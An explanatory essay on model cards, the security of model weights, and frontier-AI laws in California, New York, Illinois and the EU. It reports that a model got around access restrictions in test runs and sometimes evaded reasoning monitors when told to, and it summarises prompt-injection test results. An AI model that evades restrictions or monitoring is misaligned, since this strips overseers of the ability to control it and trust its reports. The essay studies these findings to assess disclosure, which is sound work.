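# Model cards and the security of model weights as legal duties for frontier AI developers

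## Frontier models, model weights and the developers covered by law

A model card is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence model describes what the model can do, how it was tested and where it falls short. Model weights are the numbers that make up the model. Until recently, companies decided for themselves how much to publish about their models and how well to guard the weights. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of both decisions into legal duties for developers of frontier models. The term "frontier models" ordinarily means the most capable models of their time.

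### Training, weights and access

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. During training, a program gives the model text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of one), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Developers then adjust the same weights further by training the model on smaller, selected sets of examples (fine-tuning) and on tasks where a score rewards good answers (reinforcement learning).

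Training a model produces a set of files containing its weights. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But the files can be expensive to produce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that xAI spent $490 million training its model Grok 4. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's permission or safeguards.

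Most frontier companies keep their weights on their own or rented servers and sell access through an interface. They can filter users' questions and the model's answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Anyone can then download the "open-weight" model, alter it and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the files. Protecting weights from theft serves no purpose once they are published, so the security provision in California's law covers only unreleased weights.

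Open weights are also a broader category than open source as the European Commission defines it. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025), a licence is not open source if it limits use to research or requires separate permission above a certain number of monthly users. The guidelines also exclude the most capable tier of models from the open-source exemptions.

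Many outsiders test models through an interface, but they can test only the released product, with its filters in place. They cannot see the developer's results from earlier versions, from tests with the safeguards switched off, or from tests it never disclosed. The security of the weights is even harder to observe, because a model's answers do not show how many employees can copy the files or whether anyone would notice. Even a theft may not expose weak security, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place.

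### Disclosure duties and conduct duties

Suppose a city requires restaurants to post their hygiene grade in the window. This is a disclosure duty, an obligation to publish or report something whatever the facts are, so a restaurant with a poor grade complies by posting it. The city may also require restaurants to keep a clean kitchen, which is a conduct duty, and a restaurant with mice breaks that rule even if it posts its grade honestly. The case for requiring the notice depends on what customers will do with the information, while the case for requiring a clean kitchen depends on the harm that dirt causes and on the city's ability to define "clean".

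Requiring developers to publish their test results is like requiring a restaurant to display its hygiene grade, and requiring them to keep weights safe from a named class of attacker is like requiring it to keep its kitchen clean. The comparison is imperfect because a public inspector awards the hygiene grade, whereas the developer usually writes its own model card.

The US state laws combine disclosure with rules on conduct. They require the largest developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The state can hold a developer accountable for failing to follow its framework, but the developer chooses the standard of conduct that the framework sets.

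### Who is covered

Whether the law covers a developer depends mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the hardware performs in training. The state laws set a threshold but don't specify how to count the operations. The European Commission offers two methods in its guidelines. The Sorbonne Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* points out that the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

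One method starts from the model's design. For many large language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The six arises because each weight takes part in about two operations as a token passes forward through the model and about four more as the correction passes back. In the Commission's own example, 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

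The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

that is, the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice.

The three US states use the same threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. Those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are large frontier developers and have heavier duties. A start-up with little revenue must therefore still provide a basic report on any frontier model it trains. A small laboratory counts as a large frontier developer if its corporate group's revenue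 is above the $500 million threshold.

The New York State Senate (2026) wrote both figures into the final form of the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also includes them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three statutes as one regulatory template. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based.

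The EU sets its compute threshold ten times lower and gives it a different legal effect. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so belongs to the tier with "systemic risk". The provider can contest this classification. The European Commission can also place a model in the tier by decision, regardless of its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The tier has no revenue test.

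Published estimates from Epoch AI show how far apart the two lines are. The figure for Grok 4 comes from a separate Epoch AI summary.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above the US state line (10^26)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Yes | Uncertain |
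| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

GPT-4 is below the US threshold by a factor of almost five, and Grok 4 exceeds it by about the same factor. The hardware formula gives a rough check on the Grok 4 figure. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. For another model, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that half of that is achieved in practice. With those values, the formula gives 4.4 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hours are themselves an estimate, which Epoch AI scaled up from what it knew about Grok 3.

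These models illustrate the legal definitions but not the duties, because their developers released all of them before the US laws took effect. Epoch AI found no model above 10^26 operations of training compute before Grok 3 in February 2025. It extrapolates that about 30 models will exceed that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### When a developer publishes no figure

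A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is covered whether or not it publishes the figure, which it can work out from its hardware records. Outsiders have more difficulty telling who is covered, and SB 53 does little to help them, because it does not require developers to include training compute in their reports on new models.

Outsiders then have to infer the figure. Where Epoch AI lacks details of the hardware or the data, it estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to the scores of models whose compute it knows. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. That is accurate enough to place GPT-4 below the US threshold, but not to tell which side of the threshold a model near it falls on. An average error would put GPT-4.5 at 1.4 × 10^26, above the threshold.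 Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate compute for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use extra computing while they answer.

So a developer just above the threshold could stay silent, and nobody could show from public evidence that it owed a report. Regulators can get more information than the public. In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission of a model in the systemic-risk tier, and the Commission expects an estimate accurate to within 30%, with written assumptions. The Commission can also demand information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state. The state will then at least know which companies consider themselves covered. In California, the Department of Technology must review the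 definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them, but only the legislature can act on its advice.

### A capable model trained cheaply

Compute is a rough proxy for capability. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act describes it as only one of the relevant approximations. Transformer magazine's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

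Training compute is the least reliable proxy for capability when a model is distilled. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. By the design formula, a hypothetical student with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text from a frontier model, needs 6 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the US threshold. None of the three state laws has a clause on distillation, so the student is not a frontier model, however capable it is. If the company also trained the teacher, it remains a frontier developer, but it does not have to report on the student.

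The EU result depends on where the training text came from. The European Commission counts the compute spent on generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples, but not the compute spent on training the teacher. If the teacher has a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token, generating 10 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^25 operations and raises the student's total to 2.6 × 10^25, well inside the tier. If the developer had taken the same text from a public dataset, the total would have stayed at 6 × 10^24, and the Commission could bring the model into the tier only by a decision based on its capabilities.

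New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version passed before the governor's amendments, also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its own training compute cost more than $5 million. The student model above would have qualified, since its training costs about $7 million at the roughly $2 per chip-hour implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4. But the duties in that version applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so the clause would have covered a large company's own smaller distilled models but not those of a newcomer that distilled another company's model. The final act dropped the clause. California's legislators acknowledged the wider problem in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies, or models behind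 the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### From proposal to statute

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany a trained model. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits and to invest in protecting unreleased weights, both of which became subjects of later laws.

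California's legislature went much further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections and a means of full shutdown in place before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as a pared-down version of SB 1047 that focuses on the point of release. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

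New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

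## What a model card is and what it contains

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues called for every released model to come with a record of one or two pages. Most of the models they had in mind did one job, such as detecting faces or scoring comments. Companies had already put computer vision systems into use when researchers found that the systems made more errors with some groups, such as darker-skinned women.

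An overall accuracy figure can hide this kind of failure, because good results for a large group outweigh bad results for a small one. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report results separately for each group of people, for combinations such as older women, and for conditions such as dim lighting or certain cameras.

### The nine sections and their readers

Mitchell and colleagues list seven kinds of reader for a model card, from engineers to the people a model affects, but they don't assign each kind a section. The uses they describe match the card's nine sections roughly as follows.

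| Section | Contents | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence | Anyone tracing a fault to a version or looking for a conflict of interest |
| Intended use | Purposes and users the developer had in mind; uses to avoid | Organisations deciding whether to adopt the model |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | Software developers building on the model |
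| Metrics | Error measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Practitioners weighing one kind of error against another |
| Evaluation data | Test sets and the reasons for choosing them | Researchers repeating or comparing tests |
| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups in the data | Practitioners looking for sources of bias |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by group, condition and combination | Policymakers and people the model affects |
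| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | Policymakers and people seeking a remedy |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in testing, further tests needed | The next team to test or adopt the model |

The metrics section has to serve readers whose interests conflict. A company that runs a surveillance system wants it to miss few suspects, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. The paper recommends that developers list both error rates and explain which one they prioritized.

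One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a smile detector, tested on a public set of celebrity photographs. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than with other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men overall than among women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might suit an app that picks out fun moments but might not suit a diverse audience. They also acknowledged that their test was incomplete because the photographs had no labels for skin type, which earlier research had linked to errors.

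The other example covers two versions of a classifier, built by Google's sister company Jigsaw, that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The test used template sentences with different identity terms inserted, so that each group appeared in both toxic and harmless comments. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", and version 5 did much better. A card for version 1 would have misled a user of version 5, so the paper calls for a new card with each release. The training data was proprietary, so this card, one of the earliest, describes it only in outline, as the paper expressly allows.

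Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creator, and they recommended outside audits in addition to the cards.

### From narrow models to general ones

A general model can answer medical questions, write software and operate a computer, so a short list of groups and conditions cannot cover its uses. Its behaviour also depends on the product around it. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare a model to an engine, which cannot go anywhere without the rest of the car. They credit Meta with formalising the "system card", which describes the model together with the product around it.

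Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. Sidhpurwala and colleagues count 22 system cards published by Meta, mostly on how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see. OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards for frontier models, Google prefers "model card", and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes". The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction from "model card" to "system card", but a later entry refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card".

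OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, shows how the contents of model cards changed. It described tests by more than 50 outside experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities, and compared an early version's answers with those of the version OpenAI launched. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became the independent non-profit METR, had checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI organised the results mainly by type of hazard, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had organised theirs by group of people. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its training compute or the make-up of its training data.

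### Training data and capabilities in current cards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and its card, *System Card* (2026), on 22 September 2026. OpenAI had published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. That card opens with a summary, which OpenAI also published on a separate page as *Safety overview* (2026).

Current model cards contain little information about training data. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, in part to reduce personal information, but in the section on data and training it names no dataset and gives no quantity of data or compute. Anthropic's account hardly changes between releases. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a more recent Anthropic card, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful difference between its training section and earlier ones.

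The gap matters because a model can score well on a test if it saw the questions in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic then corrected the card because it had also trained on the public test puzzles. The error did not affect the scores in the corrected card, which came from a separate, semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on. But no reader could have discovered the error from the original text.

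Capability tests get far more space. Anthropic reports gains over Opus 5 in coding, computer use, mathematics and long professional tasks. It also reports that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two forms of a more powerful model released three weeks earlier, on many tests. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026), relies more on anecdotes, such as a tester who moved 680,000 lines of code in under a day. These anecdotes show that a result is possible but not how often the model fails.

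OpenAI reports some results in enough detail for readers to check the calculation. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, Astra scored 68.2 before an adjustment for length. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because longer answers tend to earn more points. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost 1.47 × 1,185 ÷ 500, or about 3.5 points, leaving the reported 64.7. Readers cannot tell from this calculation whether OpenAI ran the test correctly, and OpenAI revised its HealthBench figures 19 days after release because of a misconfiguration.

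### Dangerous capabilities

Both companies compare each model with thresholds from their safety frameworks. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Its main evidence is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. The card's summary gives this conclusion without scores, and to judge it, readers also need the assessment of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly relied on the company's earlier assessment of Fable 5.

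Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development work. The speedup is hard to measure, and estimates can fall close to a doubling. According to thezvi, METR estimated in a report on a more advanced internal model that AI speeds up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3.

OpenAI, by contrast, states that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and devise ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Crossing a threshold obliges the developer to add costly controls, so readers have less reason to doubt this admission than a finding that a model stayed below the threshold. However, a claim of unusual power can also help to sell a product.

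### Alignment tests and safeguards

Alignment tests examine whether a model acts as its developer intends, particularly when it works as an agent, carrying out a series of actions with little supervision. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on its automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. But the card also reports that, in tests of agents without the released product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than the other models Anthropic evaluated.

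OpenAI gives more of the numbers in the main text. In one test, models doing office work met a warning or an access restriction. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI built this test after training had finished, so Astra could not have learned the test itself. But OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misconduct, is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The drop in recorded violations is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would be if monitoring had stayed equally effective.

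Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity "jailbreak", a prompt that defeats safeguards such as filters and monitoring, and that it has temporarily set its cyber filters to block more than they need to. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the Opus 5.5 card does not describe.

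OpenAI says it monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools. It also discloses two security measures for the model's weights, encryption and stricter access controls for saved copies, but does not specify in that passage which attackers these measures would stop.

### Outside testing and the decision to release

Outsiders test some models before release, on terms that the developer sets or negotiates. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 through an interface, under an unpaid agreement, and used five tasks to study the model's effect on AI research. METR drafted a summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic describes the findings of external testing as "consistent with" its own conclusion about AI research. This modest claim should not be read as a stronger one, because METR states that it did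 not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess alignment.

OpenAI imposed tighter terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. Testers may also receive a different version from the one customers get. thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which was stronger at AI research than the released model.

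The decision to release comes at the end of this process and is often the least explained part. In Anthropic's card, the capability level determines the safeguards. Opus 5.5 is at CB-1, so it gets the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. For Astra, OpenAI's framework required safeguards even for internal use, and OpenAI paused workloads that did not comply. It would help readers most to know in advance which result would have stopped the release. thezvi complains that Anthropic had not made clear how high a score on the biology tests for Mythos 5.2 would have triggered the next threshold.

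### Interpreting one result

OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra, against 27.0% for Sol, in a test by the security company Gray Swan. The attacks were prompt injections, instructions hidden in material such as a web page or a file that try to redirect an agent. To interpret the 8.5%, a reader needs to know:

- **what counts as success:** the agent takes a harmful action, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment;
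- **how many tries the attacker gets:** 15 for each scenario;
- **where the attacks come from:** Gray Swan selected 1,810 from its attack arenas of early 2026, months before Astra's release, so the figure does not show what an attacker who had studied Astra could do;
- **which version ran:** Astra had its safeguards on, but OpenAI does not state beside the figure whether Sol did;
- **how common such attacks are in ordinary use:** the test cannot answer this.

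The 8.5% rate counts success in any of 15 attempts, so the chance of success on a single attempt may be much lower. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.085, and p is about 0.6%. If the attacks always work in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the chance on a single attempt is 8.5%. OpenAI's chart also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, which show where Astra falls between these extremes.

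The same card also measures this property with OpenAI's own automated attacks. The share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18, compared with about three in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of automated attacker that it uses in its internal test, so Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

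### Documents that resemble model cards

A datasheet describes a dataset, including who labelled the examples and under what instructions, whereas a model card describes the model trained on it. Mitchell and colleagues intended developers to publish both. A technical paper explains a method so that other researchers can assess or reproduce it, and need not cover misuse or the reasons for release. OpenAI titled its GPT-4 report as a technical paper but left out most of the method.

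A safety framework sets thresholds for all of a developer's models, and a card reports where one model stands against them. If the thresholds change, cards from before and after the change could report the same verdict against different standards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons.

A periodic risk report covers several models at a given date. Anthropic published one, its *Risk Report* (February 2026), and then another in August. The August report builds an argument from numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and discusses how each claim could be wrong. The Opus 5.5 card takes its overall finding of "low" alignment risk from the August report. Anthropic has also published a sabotage risk report that is closer to a model card because it covers a single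 model, Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed that report from outside the company with access to an unredacted version, so it could compare the argument with evidence that the public did not have.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Developers normally publish a model card when they release a model. They could also publish one for a model that never leaves the company, but internal models tend to appear in risk reports instead. Anthropic's August report has notes on unreleased models, refers to one only as "Model 2", and describes a review before internal use. It also argues that catastrophic harm from certain forms of misalignment is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside customers' use. If that is right, the period of greater danger from those forms has already begun when a card is published at release.

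Developers have to decide when an updated model is new enough to need its own card. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 a separate *System Card* (2026), although it concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model at the time. OpenAI covered two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the Astra card. Either approach can work if readers can tell which results belong to which model. With an appendix, readers may apply the main card's results to a model that was never given those tests.

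When a developer changes its filters after release, the system card goes out of date, but a model card in the narrow sense remains accurate because the weights have not changed. After changing some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic edited that model's card and marked some reported concerns as relating to the earlier version. A developer can also release one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two such configurations, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so a reader has to check which one produced each result.

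Suppose a developer publishes a model card six weeks after releasing the model. The card still fits the definition, and later customers and researchers can use it, but companies that adopted the model in the first week had to decide without it. The developer may have finished its tests before release and withheld the results for six weeks, or it may have run the tests afterwards and released the model without knowing the results. Readers can tell which happened only if the card gives the dates of the tests and says which version of the model the developer tested.

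## How complete and reliable published cards are

A developer may publish a model card late, publish none, or publish one that omits important results or gets them wrong. Anyone can see whether a card exists, and researchers can compare its contents with a checklist, but few outsiders can verify its figures because the developer runs most of the tests itself.

### Missing and late cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but published no card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break several voluntary commitments. Under the White House commitments of 2023, Google had committed to reporting on every major release more powerful than the state of the art. It had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul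 in May 2024. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. Google planned only one such report per model family. According to Fortune, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that the public might then get no separate results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave differently from the base model. The longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in late June.

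In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, which it had not confirmed when asked in April (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The dispute was partly about when a model counts as released, since Google had called the March version a preview. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model. By that definition, the card was three weeks late and the detailed report about three months late.

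xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether one existed and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Outsiders therefore had the company's word that tests had taken place and no way to judge them.

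OpenAI also had lapses that year. It published the card for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks after release, and it published no safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. This is a defensible reading of the White House pledge, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art, but it leaves users of a widely available model without a card.

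The case of Grok 4.5 is less clear. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the model launched on 8 July 2026, six months after California's law took effect. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) claimed that it came with no card or safety benchmarks. The article is weak evidence because Park is apparently an AI writer, which the website calls a "Forkast mind". SpaceXAI, as xAI now also calls itself, has published a card for Grok 4.5, so either the article was wrong or the card came later. The company says the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities in order to show where it is most useful.

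Late publication of a card is hard to establish afterwards unless someone recorded what was online on the day the model was released. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives the date each card was last updated. Seven older Gemma models all have the date 25 February 2025, which does not show when their cards first appeared.

### What completeness scores measure

The longest-running measure of completeness covers companies rather than single cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model (such as data and computing), 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the developer discloses its measures against theft of the weights. The researchers assigned the scores using reports that companies submitted and, for six companies,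 information the researchers gathered themselves.

The average score on the Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the rise came from a change in method that let companies publish new information in their 2024 reports to the Index, which they did for 16.6 indicators on average. The fall is also hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14.

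Newcomers do not explain all of the fall. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, an average of 15.5. The new indicators may account for some of these losses, but companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, so at least some companies can disclose extensively. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, the same kind of problem that led Anthropic to correct its card for Claude Opus 4.5.

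In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the scoring of public documentation for 50 models. Their software searched public sources, and three AI agents voted on whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. This cost less than $3 in total. Safety evaluations and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, made up 45% of the score. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

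The largest gap was in tests for deception, where the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points (4 per model), or 74%. They lost 62% of the available points on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58% on child safety. The paper should be read with caution, though, because its text describes 23 subsections and its scoring table lists 36.

The Atlas gives xAI about 80%, and the Index gives it 14 out of 100. Much of the difference comes from their checklists. Seventy of the Index's indicators cover things outside the model, such as where the data came from, how much energy training used and who uses the product. A company that publishes safety results but little about its data or customers will do well in the Atlas and badly in the Index. The scorers may also have differed in strictness, and the two studies may have used documents from different dates.

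Mamirov and colleagues also compared 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65% included a safety evaluation, though it was often superficial, and about 20% covered interpretability, which is how well people can understand the way a model reaches its outputs. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes the cards hard to compare automatically.

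This work follows a 2024 study of some 32,000 cards by Liang and colleagues. Mamirov and colleagues cite that study as evidence that Hugging Face represents documentation practice across the wider field. Most models in that field are smaller, so the averages are a poor guide to the long system cards of OpenAI or Anthropic.

A smaller but more detailed study, *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), drew up 43 ethical requirements from guidelines and earlier research and checked ten cards against them. All ten covered the quality of the data, the training process or the results, but none explained how the developer protected the model against external threats. Five came from a group that earlier studies had singled out for praise, so ordinary cards are probably less complete.

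A high completeness score can mislead because it shows only that a developer documented its tests. A developer could describe a poor test in full and score better than one that ran an excellent test and wrote two sentences about it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results in a common format, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat a high score as proof of good testing.

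Evidence is mixed on whether reporting is improving. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found reporting on outside audits had become worse, and notes that system cards often mention outside testers only in general terms. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Both may be right, since a card can grow longer and still give little detail about outside testers' methods. All these studies predate the cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

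### Whether the figures are correct

People who score a card for completeness do not rerun its tests. Errors become public mainly when a company corrects itself, as Anthropic did over its training puzzles and OpenAI did over its HealthBench scores. These corrections show that cards contain mistakes, but they do not show how many remain.

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the same version of the model, the questions, the prompts and any tools the model used. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that even a very detailed report may not make repetition possible, because developers sometimes use private versions of models or private tests. They also note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. These cases show that companies under commercial pressure sometimes mislead the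 public about safety, but they are not evidence that any AI developer has falsified a card.

Companies sometimes publish facts that embarrass them. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reports that xAI's own documents show that its Grok Code Fast 1 model violated the safety policy the company had just published. AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies, had pointed out the violation. But readers still depend on companies to publish such facts.

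### How an accurate card can mislead

The developer normally chooses the tests and decides what counts as a pass. In its 2025 safety framework, xAI judged the risk of losing control of a model partly by MASK, a test of honesty, and accepted any model that was dishonest less than half the time. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that meeting such thresholds is little evidence of safety. It adds that xAI also required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, as a limit on misuse, but did not say whether the model had met this limit.

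Many tests are also too small or narrow to support a broad conclusion, a weakness *BioTIER* (2026) finds in existing biosecurity benchmarks. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. If a model gets about half of 33 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%. A new model could therefore score ten percentage points higher than the old one by chance.

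A low score may also reflect weak elicitation, the researchers' term for drawing out what a model can do. Scores depend on the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing time the model gets to answer. A developer has little commercial reason to push for a score that would take its model over a threshold. Leaving safeguards on during a test can also lower the score, because the model may refuse questions it could answer. The card would then understate the danger if users later found a way around the safeguards.

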